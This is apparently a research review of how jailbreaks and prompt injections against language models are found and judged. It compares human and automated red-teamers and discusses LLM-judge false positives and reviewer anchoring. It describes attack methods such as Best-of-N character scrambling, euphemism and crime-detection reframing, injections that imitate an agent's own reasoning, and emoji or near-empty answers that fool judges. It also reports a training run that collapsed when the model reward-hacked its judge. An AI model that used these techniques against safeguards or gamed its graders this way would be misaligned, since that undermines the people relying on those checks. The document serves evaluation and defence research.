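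Human review takes a lot of time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found that crowdworkers without AI help took 54 seconds on average to label a conversation excerpt of about 600 characters. At that speed, one person would need about 150 hours to read the 10,000 replies that a Best-of-N attack can generate for a single request. In a red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, entrants had to show that a flaw was statistically likely to recur. The judges worked nonstop all weekend to assess the submissions by hand, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University.

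### What testers are told to look for

A reviewer can only assess what a tester has provoked, and testers look for what their instructions mention. Those instructions vary widely in how specific they are. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). Some instructions named one risk and broke it into subcategories, while Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked people in 2022 only to "make the AI behave badly".

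To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions written for human testers and had a model rewrite them to target three kinds of harm, each described at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the descriptions were, from broadest to most specific, "physical harm", "loss of life" and a request for instructions for making a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The researchers gave each set to the same AI attacker, which wrote 100 attacks and used PAIR to refine them against each of five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results, which an LLM judge scored.

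The testers in this experiment were AI agents, although the original instructions came from exercises with people. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Kind of harm | Broad description | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The success rate was also higher when the instructions included examples of what to look for (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and lower when they defined harm explicitly (15.1%, against 18.7% without). Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. In the statistical model, switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different target. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker.

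The results for examples and definitions are the weakest part of the study. Only some of the five original texts had examples, so any other difference between those texts and the rest could explain the result. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean better testing. An attacker told to look for "physical harm" can pick a mild topic that the target will readily discuss, while one told to get instructions for making a poison has a much harder task. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad description to about 5% with either of the others.

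It isn't clear how much of this applies to people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a model's safety training, which wouldn't happen to a human tester. But instructions do narrow what people look for. Ren and colleagues interviewed a tester who worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A test like that will miss a harmful reply that uses none of the listed terms.

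*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to find new risks and specified topics when it wants more structured tests. OpenAI's testers discovered, for example, that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's voice, a risk that probably nobody would have thought to specify in advance.

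### Why practitioners still work by hand

Of the 15 people in the main round of interviews by Ren and colleagues, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on them, saying the tools didn't fit their needs, performed poorly or weren't accurate. One, who worked on a social media company's comment-writing bot, said some content still needed manual review because recognising harm often takes human thinking.

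The interviewees were more positive about using AI for narrower tasks. One team used ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many variants for testing, so a small group could produce far more material. Another interviewee wanted experts in each field to write the first examples and principles, which developers would then use to train automated tools.

The interviews explain why the interviewees distrusted the tools, but they don't show that the tools were worse than people, because Ren and colleagues didn't test any tools. They interviewed only 15 people, of whom five were university researchers and more than half had less than a year's experience. The study came out in November 2025, so the interviews don't cover tools built on this year's models.

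Some human testers in these organisations reported interference from managers. One said his boss had hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another said managers ordered his team to stop after it found a serious flaw in a weather prediction system. Even a skilled tester's findings may not reach the final report if the employer doesn't want them.

### Seeing the AI's verdict first

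Many teams have people check an LLM judge's verdicts instead of labelling outputs from scratch. This can pull the reviewer towards the judge's answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

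Schroeder and colleagues measured how AI suggestions affect human labelling in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. They labelled themes in conversations, mainly about health and vaccination, a task that resembles harm review only in requiring judgement. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the crowdworkers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them.

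The researchers then used the human labels to grade GPT-4, as a team validating a judge would. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. Some suggestions may have been real improvements that people had overlooked, but the second set of labels was no longer an independent test.

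Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, so it can't detect when they agree because they all saw the same AI suggestions, and it may even hide the problem. Highlighting GPT-4's labels on the screen in advance raised the share of labels that all five people chose from 8% to 38%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with known answers to measure how many errors people caught. The researchers showed 2,784 participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written these figures themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what to count.

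For people checking a safety judge, the equivalent of that last group is a reply that seems to comply but breaks no rule, or one that breaks a rule politely. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they can't say how much of the 31% was due to the suggestions and how much to the difficulty. Participants who liked AI let more errors through than sceptics did. Those who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no real difference.

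A reviewer who defers to the judge makes the judge look better but catches fewer of its mistakes. If a judge gets 90 out of 100 verdicts right, and a reviewer who decides independently is also right 90% of the time, they will disagree on 18 replies. The judge is wrong in 9 of those, so the reviewer catches 9 of its 10 errors. If the reviewer instead sees the verdicts and accepts half of them without thinking, agreement rises from 82% to 91%, but the reviewer catches only 4 or 5 of the errors.

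The obvious remedy is blind review, in which the reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict. The reviewers who checked the judge for *SynChain* saw the task, the log, the final response and any files the agent had produced, but not the judge's decisions. Their agreement with the judge still had a kappa of 0.91, which is much stronger evidence than the same figure would be if they had seen the verdicts.

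Blind review doesn't seem to take longer per item, at least for short texts. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues spent 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Blind review of long transcripts may take longer, because an LLM judge that cites particular messages can save the reviewer a lot of reading.

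Most of the added work comes from the extra replies and the extra disagreements. If reviewers know that they will see only flagged replies, hiding the judge's verdict achieves nothing, so the team has to mix in replies that the judge passed. Adding an equal number of these doubles the reading. Someone also has to settle the disagreements, and in the example above, the reviewer was wrong in 9 of the 18.

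A compromise that takes less work is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the judge's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced their reliance on AI advice. Reviewers can then read the judge's reasons and change their minds, but the team should measure the judge's accuracy against their first verdict.

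## Which methods find character-level attacks?

Simple programs are the best tool for provoking character-level failures, because they can try thousands of misspelled versions of a request for a few dollars. Telling which replies are real failures is harder, because misspelled requests tend to produce strange replies, and a judge that reads thousands of them will get some wrong.

### How a model reads text

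A language model receives text as numbers instead of letters. Software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which range from single characters to whole words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Many developers build that list with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats until the list is long enough. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un" and "happiness".

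Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for fake "r3views". A person easily reads this as "reviews". The tokeniser probably has no entry for that spelling, so it splits the word into short pieces, and the model receives different numbers from the ones for "reviews". The model was trained on enough odd spelling to interpret the word correctly much of the time. But if its safety training covered mainly ordinary spelling, it may interpret the request correctly but fail to refuse it.

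### Thousands of variants for a few dollars

A 40-letter request can be capitalized in 2^40 ways, or about a trillion. Nobody knows in advance which will work, and trying them takes no skill.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) showed that repeated random changes to a request's text can find successful attacks. The program altered each of 159 HarmBench requests by scrambling the middle letters of longer words, switching letters between upper and lower case, and replacing a few characters with their neighbours in the ASCII code. It sent the altered request to the target model and had GPT-4o judge the reply. It repeated this with new random changes until GPT-4o reported a success or the program reached 10,000 tries. The researchers set the amount of each change by checking that people could still read the requests.

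When asked once in ordinary spelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and to 78% with 10,000. For GPT-4o, it was 50% with 100 versions and 89% with 10,000. The 100-version run on GPT-4o cost $9 and could send up to 15,900 messages, which would take a person typing one a minute about 265 hours.

The success rate rises with the number of tries, N, in a fairly regular way:

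−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are numbers fitted to each model. The two GPT-4o figures give a b of about 0.39, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 75% after 1,000 tries. Using only the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A tester who can run only a limited number of tries can therefore estimate how often an attacker who makes many more would succeed.

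A program with access to a model's internals can use them to guide its search. The GCG attack, for example, uses them to choose which characters to change in a string appended to the request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG for 250 steps with 512 candidates at each, or up to 128,000 candidates for one string. A Qwen3 judge rated the attack successful on 18% to 34% of 50 requests, depending on which of three small models they attacked. Outsiders testing a closed model can't run this kind of search.

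Testing agents can still help, because they change the wording while the program changes the characters. Hughes and colleagues had an attacker model write and revise a passage to put before the requests. Combining such passages with random character changes raised success rates by up to 35%. They also combined the character changes with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

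The procedure reliably finds altered requests that work, but when the researchers sent one of these requests again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. A tester trying to confirm a finding may therefore wrongly dismiss it. If a variant works 20% of the time, five more attempts will all fail with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. Reducing that risk below 5% takes 14 attempts.

### Do newer models resist these attacks?

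The best evidence here on newer models comes from Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, who tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They treat a model's defences as four checkpoints, which check for suspicious words and suspicious intent in the request, and harmful words and harmful intent in the reply. They use the checkpoints to organise their tests and don't claim that the models are built this way. They wrote 13 kinds of disguise, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests.

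Three of the disguises targeted the first checkpoint. One replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, another splits the request into fragments that the model must join, and the third uses euphemisms. Claude Sonnet 4 graded every reply from 0 (complete refusal) to 3 (full compliance). The table shows the average grade as a percentage of the maximum.

| Form of the request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
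|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Look-alike symbols | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Fragments | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Euphemisms | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |

The character changes gave the attacker no advantage on any of the three models, and may even have made the models more likely to refuse. The researchers read replies by hand and found that models recognised the disguise, with Claude sometimes describing the trick before refusing. But the drop on GPT-5 is tiny. The grades behind those percentages total 18 out of a possible 243 for plain requests and 16 for look-alike symbols, so two replies each scoring one grade lower would account for it.

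Rewording requests worked far better. Euphemisms roughly doubled the score on GPT-5 and Claude, and disguising a request as a question about detecting or investigating a crime produced scores of 82% to 91%. Those last scores are more debatable, because the judge had to decide when advice on spotting a crime becomes advice on committing one. The judge matched manual labels on 91 of 100 replies, but it was also one of the three models being attacked.

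These results don't necessarily contradict the success of Best-of-N, which relies on repeated attempts. Apart from a check on eight requests, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sent each altered request only once. An attack that works once in 200 tries would produce, on average, less than half a success in 81 single attempts, so they would almost certainly report that it does nothing. With 100 tries per request, the same attack would succeed on about 39% of requests, which is close to what Best-of-N achieved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

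The study is good evidence that a single, predictable substitution no longer gets past these models, but weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying. It also didn't test encodings such as Base64, which turns a request into a string that people must decode to read. All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

### Is it the spelling or the repetition?

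A model may comply with a request in ordinary spelling if someone asks often enough. To show that the altered characters matter, a tester has to try the plain request as many times as the altered one.

Hughes and colleagues tried each request 500 times with altered characters on three models. The altered versions succeeded for 24% to 68% of requests, depending on the model. This was 3.5 times the rate for repeated plain requests on two of the models and 22 times on the third, which implies that the plain versions succeeded for between 3% and 19% of requests. Most of the effect on these models therefore came from altering the characters rather than from repeating the request.

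Repetition matters more on a weaker model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. With one try each, none succeeded, whichever of three evaluators they used. With 100 tries each, the results depended heavily on the evaluator:

| Who judged the replies | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| A search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
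| One of the researchers, reading by hand | about 42% |

The last figure is informal because the reader had no fixed criteria. But if it is roughly right, an attack that gets 100 tries on this model has to succeed on well over 42% of requests before testers can attribute any of its success to the altered characters. A tester who compared it with a single plain request would mistake the effect of repetition for an effect of the altered characters.

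### How false alarms add up

The gap between 42% and 100% in that table comes largely from replies that avoid the usual refusal phrases without helping anyone. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent text among them that merely contained words from the request. Even rare mistakes of this kind add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, then over N harmless replies:

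chance of at least one false success = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 tries per request, the chance of at least one false positive on a request is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A target that never complied would therefore appear to fail on about 63% of the requests in a benchmark.

| False positive rate | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
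| 1% | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Best-of-N can look stronger than it is for this reason, especially beside an attack that gets only one try per request.

The table shows a worst case in one respect, because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every request, while judges tend to make their mistakes on particular requests. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of replies to a tenth of the requests and never errs on the rest. Its average false positive rate is still 1%, but after 100 tries it would report false successes on about 10% of the requests, compared with 63% if errors were equally likely on all of them.

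A better judge is of limited help in a long search. To keep the chance of at least one false success below 5% over 10,000 tries, a judge would need a false positive rate of about 5 in a million. Confirming a rate that low would take around 600,000 labelled harmless replies, even if the judge misclassified none of them, and that is too many to collect in practice. A search of 100 tries would require about 6,000. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, so a team choosing a judge for a long search needs to know its false positive rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that rate alongside recall because false positives directly raise the measured success rate.

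Altered characters also make false positives more likely, because a target that receives garbled text may work on the text itself instead of answering the request. Hughes and colleagues found that many of their judge's false positives were replies that restated or tried to decipher the request. Others were very short or in another language. The researchers wrote simple rules to catch these, such as ignoring any reply that had 50 words or fewer or that differed from the request by no more than eight words.

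Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translated the replies back into English. The refusal-phrase search gave this attack a success rate of 96%, the highest of eight attacks, while the Qwen3 judge gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 replies from Vicuna, one of the targets, and found that 31 only translated the request.

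The original Best-of-N figures don't have this inflation, because Hughes and colleagues read every flagged reply themselves and reclassified the false alarms. However, their standard was fairly lenient, since they counted any reply that gave relevant information, even if incomplete. The inflation that *A Coin Flip for Safety* found arises when researchers take the judge's verdict as final.

Manual review can correct a false alarm, but it can't restore the later tries that the false alarm cut off. The correction keeps the attack from looking too strong, but it can make the attack look too weak, because one of the missing tries might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues think these missing tries are why the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 stopped rising at high numbers of tries.

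*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request, which helps with both problems. How many a person has to read depends on how rare real failures are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and the target complies with 1 in 1,000 altered requests. Over 10,000 tries, the judge will flag about 9 real failures and 100 harmless replies. Each flagged reply then has about an 8% chance of being a real failure, so a reviewer has to read 27 to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. If the target complies with 1 in 100 instead, nearly half the flags are real, and the reviewer has to read only four for at least a 90% chance.

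### Symbols that mislead the judge

An LLM judge reads tokens too, so odd symbols can change its verdict as well as the target's behaviour.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding one such weakness by accident. They were training a model with rewards from an LLM judge, which compared each answer with a reference solution. The training collapsed when the model learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

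They then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers, some of them just a punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often general-purpose models accepted these answers on the first of five question sets.

| Judge | Average over the ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
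| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The large Qwen model did much worse than the small one. Training new judges on 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a solution labeled "wrong", largely fixed the problem. These judges accepted almost none of the near-empty answers.

o1 and Claude 4 look good here, but their averages are close to the 1% in the example above, and that was enough to produce a false success on most requests within 100 tries. They weren't equally good on every set of questions either. On the second, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tried 15 attacks on judges, including an empty answer, and found that models built for reasoning were not consistently harder to fool.

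The judges in both studies grade the quality or correctness of an answer. A safety judge decides whether an answer is harmful, so it may well be better at recognizing that a colon is harmless. Even if it isn't, the 50-word rule in the Best-of-N study would have kept all of these answers from counting as successes.

Emoji can make LLM judges miss unsafe text. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2024) first tested the effect of spaces on four open safety judges, including two versions of Llama Guard. Putting a space in the middle of each word in 402 short offensive phrases reduced the share that the judges flagged by 12% on average. The space changes the tokens, and the more a split changed a word's numerical representation, the less likely Llama Guard was to classify the phrase as unsafe.

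Emoji split words in the same way and also add their own meaning, which is often cheerful. Judges flagged fewer harmful replies when jailbreaks made the target include emoji in them. Wei and colleagues report that all ten judges they tested were vulnerable, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude from that time.

A few emoji would hardly fool a human reviewer, but the reviewer has to read some of the replies that the judge passed to find these misses. The team can also delete emoji and stray spaces before the judge reads the text, which takes little compute and should undo much of the disguise. A more general defence, re-tokenisation, breaks the text into different tokens before judging. Of the eight defences that Li and colleagues tested, it blocked the most attacks, but it also made the judges substantially worse at grading ordinary answers. Having a second language model check each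 reply for tampering gave a better balance between blocking attacks and grading well, but it requires one more model call per reply.

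## Which methods find attacks hidden in misleading context?

Neither people nor automated attackers are clearly better at finding attacks hidden in misleading context. People beat an automated search in a contest published in October 2025, while an agent trained by OpenAI beat people by a wide margin in a comparison published in July 2026. The two tests counted success so differently that these results hardly contradict each other. Both tested prompt injection, in which planted instructions divert an agent's actions. There is much less evidence on false or distracting material that only makes an answer worse. With such material, recognising the failure is the harder step.

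### When false material spoils an answer

When the shop's assistant relies on the outdated returns page, a judge can recognise the mistake only by comparing the reply with the correct page. After a prompt injection, a program can often check instead whether the assistant took a specific action, such as issuing a refund.

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) tested whether questions about a passage could lead a model to give answers unfaithful to it. They used language models to write the questions, answer them and judge the answers. For each of 500 passages from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, eight attacker models each wrote three questions: a hard one, an easy one that invites a careless answer, and one built on a false premise. One false-premise question was about how the Normans' origins in southern France influenced their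 architecture, although the Normans didn't come from there. Two Llama 3.1 models answered every question, giving 24,000 answers. Three judge models then compared each answer with the passage, and an attack counted as a success if at least two judged the answer unfaithful.

| Type of question | Success against the 8-billion-parameter model | Success against the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
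| Hard | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Easy | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| False premise | 7.6% | 7.9% |

A false premise worked about twice as often as a merely hard question, and the larger model was no better at resisting it. But the false statement was in the question and the passage was accurate, so the results may not carry over to cases where an assistant finds an outdated page and the customer's question gives no hint that anything is wrong.

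The attackers never saw the answers to their questions. The researchers designed the test this way so that feedback couldn't inflate the success rates, and this also kept the judges' errors from influencing the attacks. A testing agent that could revise its questions might well do better than 8%.

The bigger problem is that the success rate depends almost entirely on the judge. This table shows how many of the larger model's answers each judge or group of judges rated unfaithful.

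| Judge | Answers called unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Command R | 0.15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.48% |
| Jury of three, all agreeing | 2.2% |
| Jury of three, majority | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% |

The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, on the same answers. Alotaibi and colleagues chose the jury's members based on how well they agreed with an OpenAI model, and measured the jury's accuracy against GPT-4o. Majority voting matched GPT-4o on more than 93% of answers, but its F1 score was 0.325. If its precision and recall were equal, the jury would have caught about a third of the answers that GPT-4o flagged as unfaithful, and about two thirds of the jury's flags would have been wrong when judged against GPT-4o. Requiring all three judges to agree raised precision to 52% and cut recall to 17%. These figures imply that GPT-4o flagged about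 4% to 6% of answers, so a judge that never flagged anything would have matched it on 94% to 96%.

A strict judge can easily be mistaken for a weak target. In a second experiment, models wrote summaries of Arabic texts and other models judged them. The Arabic model Jais-70B rated 15.7% of the summaries inaccurate, while GPT-4o rated 1.2% of the same summaries that way. The paper then gives 15.7% as the rate at which Jais itself writes unfaithful summaries, and calls Jais the worst performer. In the paper's own results, the rate for summaries Jais wrote was 6.8%, lower than for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5.

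The study doesn't compare the judges with people. One of the researchers looked through about 100 outputs from each experiment, without a labelling procedure, to check that nothing had gone badly wrong. The nearest evidence on human reviewers is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, whose participants caught most of the figures taken from the wrong row or column. Distracting material causes this kind of mistake, but the participants had the right table in front of them and only one figure to check.

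### A contest that people won

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They compared people with an automated attacker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks such as reading email and updating calendars. An attacker controls some of the text the agent reads, and wins if the agent takes a particular harmful action.

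The automated attacker tried to improve a collection of planted texts. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro read some earlier attempts and the target's responses, then wrote eight new versions. The attacker tried these on the target, another model scored them from 1 to 10, and the attacker added the best ones to the collection. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

More than 500 people entered the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Competitors typed text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and immediately learned whether the attack had worked. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one for each challenge also won $200, so people had a reason to keep working after their first success.

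People and the search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Those two figures compare many people with a single run of an automated search. Usually fewer than 500 people tried any one scenario, but if 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 95% of the time. The search was not restarted, although Nasr and colleagues found that its results varied a lot between runs and expect that restarting it would help significantly.

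Individual competitors did much worse than the crowd. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% (probably 22 scenarios). The search succeeded in 69% (20 scenarios), which was better than the other two people. The best competitor may have worked harder on some scenarios than on others, while the search had the same budget for each.

The paper also reports that people need fewer queries, and that the best participant used as few as 50. This comparison seems to count only the queries of the person who succeeded. If 300 people make 50 queries each, the target answers 15,000 queries, compared with 800 for the search.

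Success rates per attempt are also a poor way to compare people with programs, because they depend on who takes part. In one pair of challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded when the same model had a defence called PromptGuard. The higher rate is more likely to come from different people taking part, or from people reusing what they had learned, than from the defence making the model easier to attack.

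The contest strongly suggests, however, that a fixed list of known attacks is a poor test. The researchers ran AgentDojo's standard attack text and the search on a larger set of 80 test cases. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, typically after about 40 to 110 queries. The standard text never worked, with or without a defence, so a team that ran only that text would have concluded that the model was immune.

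Detectors that look for planted text before the agent acts on it didn't help much either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search got past three detectors in 90% or more of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes, such as a reminder that a step must come before the user's request. A detector that flagged all such notes would also block ordinary ones. PIGuard already reduced the agent's completion rate on normal tasks from 74% to 39%.

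### A comparison that an agent won

OpenAI's report *GPT-Red* (2026) found the opposite. Its agent, also called GPT-Red, was trained to find prompt injections and succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. The accompanying preprint, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes a training program that gives the defender a task, such as answering a question using a web search. The program then picks one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a single search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.

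GPT-Red can try several versions of an attack on the defender before it submits one. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't control, and GPT-Red earns nothing for them. If an attack passes these checks, GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was meant to make it do, while the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing its task. The program then adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and repeats the cycle with new tasks.

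As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. Early in training, GPT-Red told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later it learned to write text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, which the defender treats as a conclusion it has already reached. Attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the equivalent stage for OpenAI's recent products.

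Self-play can also teach an attacker to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of the preprint's examples, a rule forbids the defender from outputting symbols or pictograms. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem with a different automated attacker, which raised its score by repeating a phrase many times until the target echoed it, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

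### Where the human figure comes from

The 13% figure is based on an earlier public competition that OpenAI reproduced internally. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. For an attack to count, the agent usually had to take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply.

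Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the second requirement, the conditions on the reply, so the attack's success rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%. These rates are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 13%, which is supposed to be a share of scenarios.

The competition's own count by scenario doesn't fit the 13% either. Excluding four scenarios from a preliminary round, at least one person broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), the lowest share for any model. The share for GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 35%, although it joined only for the second of the two main rounds. If OpenAI had pooled people's results as Nasr and colleagues did, the human result should have been far higher than 13%.

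One possible explanation is that 13% is the average success rate of individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues say the competition scenarios already contained attacks written by people, and that they replaced each one with a new attack written by GPT-Red. They also report that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. That would be surprising if the human figure measured what a crowd achieved through weeks of trial and error, but not if it is an average over individual finished attacks.

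Many of those finished attacks may not have been written for GPT-5.1. The competition's benchmark contains 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. When Dziemian and colleagues reran them all on each model, the success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on a Qwen model, so 13% for GPT-5.1 would not be unusual. But OpenAI says that both people and GPT-Red proposed attacks against GPT-5.1, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The published accounts don't make clear which models the attacks were written for.

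The main differences between the two tests are as follows.

| | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions but no special training | GPT-Red, trained on prompt injection |
| Target | Several models, with various defences | GPT-5.1 |
| Automated attempts | One run of up to 800 queries per scenario | Repeated trials before a final attack |
| Human result | Success if anyone succeeds | Possibly the average for single attacks |
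| Prizes | $20,000, with more points for shorter attacks | $40,000, for attacks on 13 models |
| Who ran it | A team from several AI companies and universities | Gray Swan AI ran the human competition, and OpenAI later ran the agent |

Both studies had organisers with some interest in the outcome. OpenAI was testing its own attacker on its own model. In the earlier study, people from HackAPrompt, which is known for human hacking contests, organised the human side. The earlier study's lead author, Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the GPT-Red preprint, so the reversal isn't simply a dispute between rival groups.

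The human competitors also had less reason to concentrate on GPT-5.1. The organisers hid the models' names and let competitors switch between models freely, and GPT-5.1 received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 directly, and it had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models.

Some of GPT-Red's advantage is clearly real. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 on the competition scenarios, letting both models test attacks on the target in the same way, and GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios. In another test, both models had to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stopped making progress on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. These comparisons isolate the effect of GPT-Red's training much better than the comparison with people does.

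It isn't clear how many attempts each side's figure is based on, or whether OpenAI's version kept the rule about hiding the attack in the final reply. The target's settings may also have differed, since the competition ran GPT-5.1 with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Any of these differences could change the size of the gap. GPT-Red is probably a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search, but the 84% and 13% figures don't show how it would compare with a similar group of people given the same target and number of tries.

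### What people still add

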